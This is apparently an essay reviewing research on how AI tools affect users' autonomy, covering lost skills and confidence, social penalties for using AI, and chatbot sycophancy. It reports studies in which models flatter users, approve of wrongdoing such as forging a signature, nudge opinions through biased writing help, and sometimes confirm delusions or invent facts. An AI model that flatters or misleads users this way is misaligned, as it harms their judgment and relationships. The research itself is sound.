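Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez write mainly about people who use AI to help make skilled decisions, such as doctors diagnosing patients. They ask how the AI affects the user's autonomy within that area of skill, and they consider only self-governance. Like Mackenzie, they divide self-governance into competence and authenticity.

A competent user has to know when to rely on a tool and when to question it. A radiologist who sees that a patient has failed to hold their breath during an MRI pauses the scan because the image would be unreliable. Users of AI systems seldom get such warning signs. The systems tend to do worse on cases unlike their training data, but users often cannot tell which cases those are and know only the system's overall accuracy. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this interferes with metacognition, people's ability to monitor and direct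 their own thinking. A doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis because the software produced it smoothly is no longer checking whether the decision serves the patient.

Competence can also decline over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work without it. This is worse than losing the ability to do mental arithmetic by relying on a calculator, because calculators are very reliable and their serious failures are usually easy to spot. With AI, people may lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes. As AI systems improve, users will need that skill less often, but they will find it harder to stay alert for a rare error.

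AI threatens authenticity when it changes what people value without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits who they are. They cite an experiment in which people classified medical images with the help of a biased AI system and kept making errors after the researchers removed it. In another experiment, a writing assistant pushed people towards one side of a debate about social media. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, compared with 30 percent when it contradicted that opinion.

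Buijsman and colleagues consider unnoticed changes in values a more serious danger than lost skills, because people can often relearn a skill but may never discover that their values have shifted. This part of their argument also has the least evidence. Misclassifying an image is a mistake, not a change of values, and the opinion experiment questioned people soon after they had finished writing. A student who begins by wanting to understand statistics might, after a year of instant answers, want only to finish the assignment. If the student could not notice this change, it would be the kind Buijsman and colleagues describe, but none of these studies tested for it.

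### Designs that leave the work to the learner

Most of the remedies Buijsman and colleagues propose change how people and AI systems divide the work. When both do the same task and the person's job is to correct the machine, people become less attentive and get less practice. In one study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23 percent when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, by contrast, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and patients had more tests if either flagged a concern. This arrangement found more cancers, saved labor and kept the radiologist in practice.

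When people have to share a task with AI, as programmers often do, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, like the training pilots do to keep up their skills. They also want systems to warn users about unusual cases and favor "positive friction", small interruptions that prompt people to reflect on what they value. They say both ideas still need testing.

The safeguarded tutor in the Turkish school is a good example of dividing the work. Teachers supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to ask what the student had tried and then give hints, but never the full solution. Students sent it more messages than they sent the ordinary tutor, and over the four sessions more of them tried the problems themselves. The design removed the harm but did not improve exam marks, despite the large gain during practice. Because the tutor both had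 correct solutions and withheld them, the trial does not show how much each change contributed.

Other evidence suggests that hints can improve learning as well as prevent harm. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) found that people who received ChatGPT's hints learned more mathematics than people who received no help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reports that AI-supported mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when it refuses to do the work for them and asks about their strategy. In *The Impact of Unscaffolded GenAI Use on Pre-Service Teachers' AI Readiness* (2026), trainee chemistry teachers who used AI without such guidance became no better at managing their learning than a control group and did worse at designing lessons.

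Liu and colleagues are less hopeful about tutors that only ask questions. They call such measures "band-aids" because the temptation to get an instant answer remains. The Turkish trial cannot settle this disagreement, since students could open only the tutor on their laptops and adults in the room enforced this. At home, a student whose tutor refuses to give an answer can get one from another chatbot in seconds. ALEKS did not add an AI that solves problems, but its students seem to have found one elsewhere.

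Teachers may reasonably decide that an assistant should limit its help to a class of fifteen-year-olds. The nurse is an adult, and on Mackenzie's view, weak study habits would not entitle a software company to make that decision for her. She could make it herself, as Yang's programmer did by ruling out complete code, and set her assistant to give only hints until the exam. The restriction would then serve her own plan, but it would help only if she left it on when a problem became hard, which takes some of the persistence it is supposed to protect.

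## Writing with AI at work and the loss of confidence and credit

Suppose the nurse passes her course and takes a daytime job answering patients' complaints for a hospital. Most of the work is writing, and an AI assistant helps her write clearer and more tactful letters than she would write alone. If her managers judge her by the letters, she may be promoted and gain opportunities. But her self-authorization may suffer, because she may doubt that she could do the job without the assistant, and colleagues who learn how she works may credit the assistant instead of her.

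### Confidence during a single essay

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the confidence of 302 people as they wrote with a language model. All were native English speakers who had used such a model within the past month. They had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words on a question from an American high school exam, with GPT-4.1 in a chat window beside the page. Those who wrote the best 10% of essays would be paid double.

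Before sending each message, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the task on their own and how much they trusted the model to support them. The confidence rating measures self-efficacy, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for people's belief that they can do what a task requires. Park and colleagues treated changes of two points or more as real and smaller changes as possible noise.

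| Path during the session | Self-efficacy | Trust in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 56.6% | 76.5% |
| Fell | 27.5% | 1.0% |
| Fell, then recovered | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Rose | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| Rose, then returned | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Nearly four in ten people lost at least two points of confidence at some stage, and most of them had not regained it by the end. Their first ratings averaged about 6, much like those of the people who stayed stable. Across all participants, confidence fell and trust rose by an average of only about a tenth of a point with each exchange, over an average of fewer than five exchanges.

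Park and colleagues suggest that writers repeatedly see the model produce polished text faster than they could, but get few chances to confirm their own ability. An essay question also has no correct answer that would expose a bad suggestion, so writers may take fluency as a sign of quality.

No comparison group wrote without AI, so the loss of confidence may have other causes. Some people may have lost confidence because the essay was harder than they expected. The first rating also asked about academic writing in general, while the later ones asked about this essay. Most people began near the top of the scale, where they had more room to fall than to rise. Those high starting ratings cannot explain the whole loss, because most people's trust in the model began nearly as high, and only about 6 percent lost two points of trust at any stage.

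People who trusted the model more lost confidence in themselves more slowly, so the ratings don't fit well with the idea that growing trust in the model caused the loss.

### Asking for edits and asking for comments

People whose confidence fell asked the model to edit their text more often than people whose confidence stayed stable. They often had it write a draft and then revise it, or asked for several revisions in a row. People who recovered their confidence asked for feedback more often than those who did not. Writers who ask for feedback still have to decide what to change, while those who ask for an edit leave much of that decision to the model.

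Park and colleagues measured authorship by comparing each finished essay with the text the model had contributed, looking for shared three-word sequences and similar meaning. Participants also rated how much they felt like the author and how much they had controlled the writing. Those whose confidence fell had used more of the model's words and ideas than those whose confidence stayed stable, and they felt less like authors and less in control. Those whose confidence recovered felt more like authors than the first group but less than the second.

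In this study, people's sense of authorship roughly matched what they had contributed, at least when averaged over groups, but this may not always be the case. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes a proposed "ghostwriter effect", in which users become less aware of the AI's part in a text and understate it.

The nurse might protect her confidence by asking her assistant for comments and making the changes herself, but the study does not show that this would work. Ratings were lower around requests for drafts and edits, possibly because people who are already losing confidence have more reason to ask for edits. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some writers an assistant that only edits and others one that only comments. Meanwhile, the nurse would lose little except time by asking for comments instead, and this approach resembles the design of the Turkish mathematics tutor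 that gave hints and did no harm.

### Self-efficacy and self-trust

Self-trust, which Mackenzie includes in self-authorization, is broader than self-efficacy because it extends to a person's convictions and feelings. The nurse might decide that the assistant writes better letters than she does and still have no doubt about which complaints deserve an apology. Her self-efficacy at writing would have fallen, but not her self-trust. A colleague might be sure he could write any letter but trust his own judgment so little that he asks the assistant every time whether the patient has a point.

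An example in *Self trust and self confidence* shows the same difference. A woman driving off on a long vacation remembers locking her front door but goes back to check. She knows how to lock a door but won't rely on her memory of locking it.

Philosophers disagree about what else self-trust involves. In *Epistemic Self-Trust*, Dormandy (2020) points out that many accounts treat trust in other people as an attitude towards a person, with expectations about how that person will behave, but treat trust in oneself as mere reliance on one's mental faculties. A confidence rating for one essay is a small sample of self-trust if self-trust is only reliance, and hardly measures it if self-trust is an attitude towards oneself as a person.

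Repeated losses of confidence could still spread beyond the task. *Self-Trust, Social Roles, and Autonomy* distinguishes people's trust in themselves in a particular role from more general self-trust. Giving up on an exam essay need not affect any role that matters to the writer. The nurse's letters are most of her job, so if she loses confidence in them, she may also begin to doubt herself as someone who handles complaints. Park and colleagues followed people for only one session and did not test for this effect.

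A fall in confidence can also be an improvement. *Self-Trust, Social Roles, and Autonomy* argues that too much self-trust can undermine autonomy, as can too little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Trudy Govier and Carolyn McLeod both think that people need self-trust to be motivated to act autonomously, but that justified self-trust is best. Some of the essay writers, whose confidence began at about 6 out of 7, had probably overrated themselves. Park and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no samples of the writers' unaided work.

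There is some reason to doubt that most of the fall was a correction. Participants rated whether they could complete the task alone, and the task was to write 300 words in their first language. Anyone who could do that at the start of the half hour could presumably still do it at the end. A person whose rating dropped from 6 to 4 may have begun to judge their ability against the model's essay instead of an adequate one. If so, they would be underestimating their competence at the task, which McLeod regards as unjustified self-distrust.

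*AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, found that 62 raised risks to identity, authorship or self-perception, 48 raised risks to confidence, reflection or the sense of meaning, and 72 raised risks to agency and autonomy. In one of the papers, American teenagers who wrote college application essays with AI found them less personally meaningful than essays they wrote themselves. They also thought the AI's essays were better, which made them less confident in their abilities. In another paper, a health chatbot left users too confident that they could diagnose themselves.

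These counts show what researchers worry about, not how often the harm occurs. They are high partly because the reviewers used search terms such as "self-efficacy" and "agency" and kept only papers in which the self was a substantial theme. The papers date from 2013 to July 2025, so *Authorship Drift* is not among them.

### How other people judge AI users

Workers expect to lose credit for using AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. In one, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to say which tool they had used.

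Their expectations were accurate. Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and as less competent, diligent and independent than the other two groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference. It may be fair to give people less credit when they have had help, but that doesn't explain why they should get less credit for help from AI than for help from a coworker.

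Reif and colleagues then had 1,718 people act as managers and choose between job candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their candidate performed. Those who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users tended to prefer daily users. In Dolan's *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025), Reif cautions that the evaluators were judging strangers from a first impression. A colleague already known for hard work might lose less credit.

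AI users can also lose money. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants consistently paid workers, including real gig workers, less if the workers had used AI. The lower pay was linked to how much effort and agency participants thought the workers had contributed.

In Niszczota and Grützner's (2026) *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, 491 people could spend their own money to destroy the bonuses of workers who had counted small pictures in a grid. On average, they destroyed 36 percent of the bonus of workers who had used AI on every grid, and less when workers had used it less. They also destroyed more when a worker only reported not using AI than when they knew the worker had not used it, so an honest denial offered limited protection. People may care more about effort in a counting task, which requires little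 else, than in a letter, which also requires good judgment.

People can receive lower ratings without losing social recognition in Mackenzie's sense. A manager can think the nurse is a weak writer and still respect her decision to uphold a complaint. Findings that observers see AI users as less independent, or give them less credit for agency, come closer to showing a loss of recognition, because those observers doubt whether the work reflects the person's own decisions.

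### Where the penalty disappears

The best evidence on whether the stigma will fade comes from a study of software engineers. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical code. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 percent lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. It came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

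That detail is from Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment for *Where AI Use Is Normalized*. They asked 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8 percent of whom used AI to generate code, to review four pieces of code each. Randomly assigned labels described each author as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, and the results were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues found. The engineers did rate identical code lower when its author was labeled junior.

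At least some reviewers noticed the AI label, since AI came up in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the label and in only seven of 236 on code without it. Others may have missed it, as it was part of a short description of the code. Other research also found little or no penalty in some settings. In the last of Reif and colleagues' experiments, the penalty disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited AI. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that AI users hardly seem lazier to colleagues in companies that celebrate AI use, though Atlassian sells workplace software and has an interest in that conclusion.

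Familiarity may not remove the penalty everywhere. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). According to Butler and colleagues, this effect was smaller among people who favored technology but did not disappear. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also found a penalty for communication that AI had written or helped to write.

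Code may be an unusually favorable case for using AI, because reviewers can check whether it works. A letter to a bereaved family also shows that someone took the trouble to write it, and a reader may feel cheated if AI wrote most of it. The nurse could therefore face a penalty for using AI long after programmers stop facing one.

Even if the stigma faded completely, AI users might still lose confidence. Many participants in *Authorship Drift* lost confidence even though they were all used to language models and their bonus depended on the quality of their essays. Relations with colleagues could also remain tense for a different reason. *Inspired or entitled?* suggests that as AI use becomes standard, coworkers will learn less from knowing who uses it and may respond instead to how well their colleagues perform with it.

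### How lost confidence and lost credit reinforce each other

A field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) shows how people can lose opportunities because they fear looking unsure of themselves. Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorize images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. An evaluator's feedback would help decide which 30 percent to invite back at double the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that their evaluator would also see how often they had switched.

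Workers switched in 30.5 percent of cases when the evaluator could not see it and in 26.2 percent when the evaluator could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. They gave up correct answers even though they knew the evaluator had instructions to judge them on their likely accuracy in the same AI-assisted task.

The workers feared showing a lack of confidence in their own judgment. Almog let workers choose which of their qualities the public feedback on their profiles would emphasize. When that feedback would also reveal whether they had used AI more than average, the share who chose confidence in their judgment more than doubled. Their fear was realistic, because when returning workers later rated one another, they penalized switching to the AI's answer three extra times slightly more than giving one wrong answer, even though the raters' pay depended only on their partner's accuracy.

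These workers were protecting the appearance of self-trust. Someone who rejects good advice to look decisive does not trust their own judgment more as a result, and may have chosen the answer they believed was less likely to be right.

The nurse could instead hide her use of AI. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) reports that many workers do, especially when the stakes are high or the work reflects on them personally. People who are wary of disclosing their AI use aren't necessarily ashamed of the work. One person quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) explained their caution by saying, "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma."

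Hiding her use of the assistant would protect her standing for a while, but could also keep her from regaining confidence. When her manager praises a letter, she may think the assistant deserves the praise. She then relies on it more to keep up the standard, and has more to hide. If she is found out, she may lose more trust than if she had been open, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*.

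A loss of confidence can also lead to a loss of recognition. Suppose she no longer trusts her own view of a complaint and sends the assistant's draft unchanged. A colleague asks why the letter apologizes for the delay but not for the misdiagnosis, and she cannot say. He now has good reason to doubt that the decision was hers, and his doubt gives her another reason to distrust herself. Mackenzie's account predicts this kind of spiral. The experiments support some of its steps, but none followed people long enough to show whether the whole sequence occurs or how common it is.

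A manager could interrupt this loss of confidence by asking the nurse for her reasons before she drafts a letter. If he knows she uses an AI assistant and still relies on her judgment about the complaint, his praise gives her evidence of an ability she cannot attribute to the software.

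## Chatbots that tell users they are right

The AI assistant at the hospital may weaken the nurse's confidence by writing better letters than she can, but a chatbot can also make her more confident. Suppose she quarrels with her sister and describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which replies that she acted reasonably. Her self-authorization seems to have improved, because she trusts her own judgment more. But self-authorization also includes answerability, and she may now be less inclined to call her sister and explain herself.

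Researchers call language models sycophantic when they agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. Early studies looked for agreement with factual errors, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a broader tendency called social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by answering "You did what's right for you" when someone writes "I think I did something wrong".

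### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, with human judgments. They measured the share of replies that approved of what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans approved 39 percent of the time and the models averaged about 87 percent, 48 points higher.

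The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the voters had decided the poster was in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero. The models approved of the poster's behavior in 51 percent of these cases. They also approved of 47 percent of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

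Chatbots often express approval in measured language that a reader could easily take for neutral analysis. The Decoder reports the case of a person who hung trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

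Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to the human comparison in a letter to *Science*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng argued that popular online comments may not reflect ordinary social life, where people flatter one another too. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single comparison is perfect, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They defended comparing AI with strangers who have no stake in the conflict, because many people expect AI to be neutral. The nurse's best friend might take her side as often as a chatbot does, but the nurse would know to allow for the friendship.

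### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. In each case, Reddit voters had condemned the poster but GPT-4o had supported the poster. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct, and wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. All participants then rated how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior.

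| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after approval compared with disapproval | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Of the participants who had met with disapproval, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 50 percent of those who had met with approval.

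In the first experiment, some replies were warm and informal and others were machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much. The effects were larger among people who considered the adviser objective.

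Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the approving model more and were 13 percent more willing to return to it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best than that it gave the best advice.

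Warnings do not seem to solve the problem. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but they felt no less in the right and were no more willing to make amends than people who saw no banner.

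### Compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so their percentages measure the gap between people who received approval and people who received criticism. Some of that gap may exist because criticism made people doubt themselves, rather than because approval made them surer. They say they left out a neutral reply because people often read neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot, and found less harm to judgment. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one did not become less intellectually humble or more certain of their views. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants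 blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

The harms Ibrahim and colleagues found were to relationships. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. In a shorter experiment, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected a friend or relative to take more effort to understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough. If the nurse feels that way, she may not call her sister, even if the chatbot hasn't raised her opinion of her own conduct.

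*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) presents a more direct challenge. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people which way they leaned on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which offered 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned opposite ways ended up closer together if they had chatted than if they had not. Making the chatbot more sycophantic shrank this effect but still left people no further apart than those who had no chat. The chats also improved accuracy on questions with correct answers and made people more confident in their decisions.

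Conlon and Schwardmann think users picked up useful information and allowed for the chatbot's bias. Both are less likely to help in a quarrel, where the user supplies nearly all the facts and has a reputation to defend. Their experiment undermines the general claim that sycophantic advice leaves people worse off than no advice, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's approval is harmless after someone has treated a sister badly.

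### Newer models

Both studies led by Ibrahim used GPT-4o, as did Cheng and colleagues when choosing the imagined conflicts. Newer models behave differently in some respects. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested published claims on 20 models released up to September 2026. Six of eleven claims about sycophancy and deception had largely stopped being true. For example, models now rarely abandon a correct answer because a user challenges it. But their tendency to adjust praise to a user's preferences has grown stronger.

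Chatbots' advice about personal life seems to have improved less than their factual accuracy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o but still had substantial problems. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 was still markedly sycophantic on a test using requests for personal advice. They also found that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one test and the least on another, because the tests measured different behaviors. A company can therefore truthfully report progress on one kind of sycophancy while another remains.

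Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of them overall and in 25 percent of those about relationships. The rate rose from 9 to 18 percent when the user pushed back. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations with this kind of pressure. In a test that had models continue conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training.

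### Feeling right and being able to answer

In Mackenzie's terms, sycophancy seems to strengthen one condition of self-authorization, self-evaluative attitudes, and weaken another, answerability. The experiments measured neither directly. Participants said only whether they had been in the right on one occasion, and willingness to repair a relationship is not a reliable sign of answerability. Hill's deferential wife would apologize for almost anything even though she is barely answerable, and someone who has listened to a complaint and can defend her conduct may be fully answerable without apologizing.

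It is also not known who was at fault in the live chats, because only the participant described each conflict. Some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. In the imagined conflicts, voters had judged the person to be in the wrong, so the added confidence was probably misplaced, and Mackenzie asks only for appropriate self-trust.

Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This result bears more closely on answerability, because people have to understand a complaint to answer it. If the nurse's chatbot never mentions her sister's side, she will be less prepared when her sister does. A better experiment would have the other person in the conflict question participants, and record whether participants could give reasons and whether they changed their minds when they heard a good objection.

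Self-trust normally makes people more answerable, but a chatbot that tells users they are right can increase their self-trust without making them more answerable. A person may become surer of herself because she has heard objections and found that she can meet them, or because nobody raised any. The two kinds of confidence may feel alike until someone asks her to explain herself.

### Whether a chatbot's approval is recognition

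Mackenzie uses the account of self-evaluative attitudes given by Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth, who hold that people develop and keep these attitudes through recognition from others. They link self-trust mainly to love and friendship, self-respect to equal rights, and self-esteem to communities that value what a person contributes. Whether approval from a system that approves of nearly everyone can count as recognition depends on which of these attitudes it is meant to support.

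Self-respect does not require special treatment. A court recognizes each person by giving everyone the same fair hearing. Self-esteem is different, because praise for a particular achievement or decision has to depend on its merits. If the chatbot would have praised the nurse whatever she had done to her sister, its praise gives her no reason to think better of her conduct. Friendship is more complicated, because a good friend may stay loyal to her regardless of what she did and still tell her that she handled it badly.

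A sycophantic model's approval is weak evidence that a user is in the right. Suppose a model approves of 51 percent of people who are in the wrong, as in the Reddit comparison, and 90 percent of people who are in the right (an assumed figure). A user who starts out 50 percent sure of being in the right should be only about 64 percent sure after the model approves. If it disapproves, the user should be about 83 percent sure of being in the wrong. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often failed to discount the model's approval in this way, and described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

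Even selective, well-judged approval from an AI might not be recognition. Honneth follows Hegel in holding that recognition is mutual, and that it matters to people because it comes from someone whose own standing they acknowledge. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that present AI systems are not moral agents, which implies that a chatbot cannot take part in mutual recognition. It could still help the nurse trust herself, as a novel can when a reader finds her own situation in it. But its approval would not give her social recognition, because it does not change how her sister treats her. In the three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt nearly as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. However, they did not feel better understood by those people than users of the neutral chatbot did.

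### People who have had too little support

Some people need to hear that they are right. One more skeptical listener would have harmed the gaslighted woman in Benson's example. Someone whose family has belittled her for years may describe a conflict in a way that makes her look guiltier than she is. She may also have nobody else to ask. Anthropic found users who said they had come to Claude because they could not find or afford a professional.

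For someone who has been belittled, agreement and support can conflict. Ye and colleagues distinguish sycophancy about a user's position from sycophancy about the user as a person. If a belittled woman writes that she is a terrible sister, a chatbot that agrees will confirm her low opinion of herself, while one that affirms her as a person may be correcting a mistaken belief.

None of the experiments described here specifically recruited people whom others had long dismissed, so we don't know whether approval would make such people more answerable. It might well do so if they stay silent because they assume that their reasons don't count. But a chatbot usually can't tell from the user's account alone whether the user is a victim or is describing a partner unfairly. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one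 side. That reply could help a mistreated user recover her self-trust, but it could also help a user who is at fault avoid a fair complaint.

Researchers also disagree about where kindness becomes flattery. Most of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed counted unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but they were divided over softened criticism and a reassuring tone. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that some qualities people perceive as sycophantic overlap with those they perceive as empathetic. So making a chatbot colder would not necessarily make it more honest, and users in distress would lose warmth they value.

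### One quarrel and two replies

Suppose the nurse has looked after her sister's children every Saturday for eleven years, and her family has always assumed that her time is free. Now that she works weekdays, she wants her Saturdays back. She texts her sister on a Friday night to say so. Her sister cannot find anyone else, misses a shift, loses the pay and calls her selfish. The nurse asks a chatbot whether she was wrong.

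A flattering chatbot might write that she set a healthy boundary and that her sister's anger shows how much her sister had taken for granted. This may be partly true, and it would please her. But the reply approves of her decision to stop and the way she announced it as if they were one act, and it leaves out the lost pay. The chatbot could have written the same reply if she had given two months' notice or none.

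A supportive chatbot could tell her that she can decide how to spend her Saturdays, that she doesn't need her sister's permission to stop, and that "selfish" is an unfair word after eleven years. It could add that texting on Friday night left her sister no time to make other plans, and ask what she would say if her sister raised this. This criticism wouldn't apply if she had given two months' notice, and it would be stronger if she had promised to help that particular Saturday.

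The second reply supports her self-respect more than the first because it defends her right to decide, while the first only praises what she did. It also prepares her to answer her sister. She might apologize for the short notice without giving up her Saturdays, or explain that earlier attempts to raise the subject had ended in shouting. If she has spent years giving in to her family, the chatbot could begin with her right to decide and spend longer on it, while still pointing out the problem with the text.

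She may object that the chatbot is taking her sister's side. If she gives a new reason, such as the earlier shouting, it should change its assessment. If she is only annoyed, it should stand by its point about the notice and repeat that the decision was hers to make. She might also leave the Friday text out of her account, and even an honest chatbot could then approve of everything she did. It would be more likely to learn of the text if it first asked how her sister had heard the news.

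## Personal advice in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Researchers arranged the conversations in the flattery experiments, but people also ask AI assistants for advice in everyday use. Anthropic found that in about 6 percent of a million conversations with its assistant, Claude, in spring 2026, users sought guidance on what to do in their own lives. More than three quarters of these conversations concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

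Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched an earlier set of Claude conversations for signs that the assistant was displacing the user's own judgment. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. Because transcripts rarely show what someone values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. They point out that doctors also have this potential, because they control a patient's treatment and shape how the patient understands the illness, though most doctors do not cause harm this way.

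The nurse who quarreled with her sister could experience all three kinds of distortion in one evening. If the chatbot stated as fact that her sister had never cared about her, it might distort her beliefs, since it has only her side of the story. If she asked whether she was a selfish person and accepted its answer as final, it might distort her value judgments. And if it wrote a text to her sister that she sent unchanged, it might distort her actions.

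| Potential distortion | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study and are shares of all conversations. The rate for severe reality distortion is 0.076 percent, which would be about 76,000 conversations a day if the daily total were a hundred million.

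### How the conversations were sorted

The sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed those with no apparent bearing on the question, such as most requests for computer code, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each kind of distortion and four risk factors in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also described what had happened in them, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into common patterns.

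To check the ratings, a person labeled 50 other conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks because, on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the right answer for everything except severe cases.

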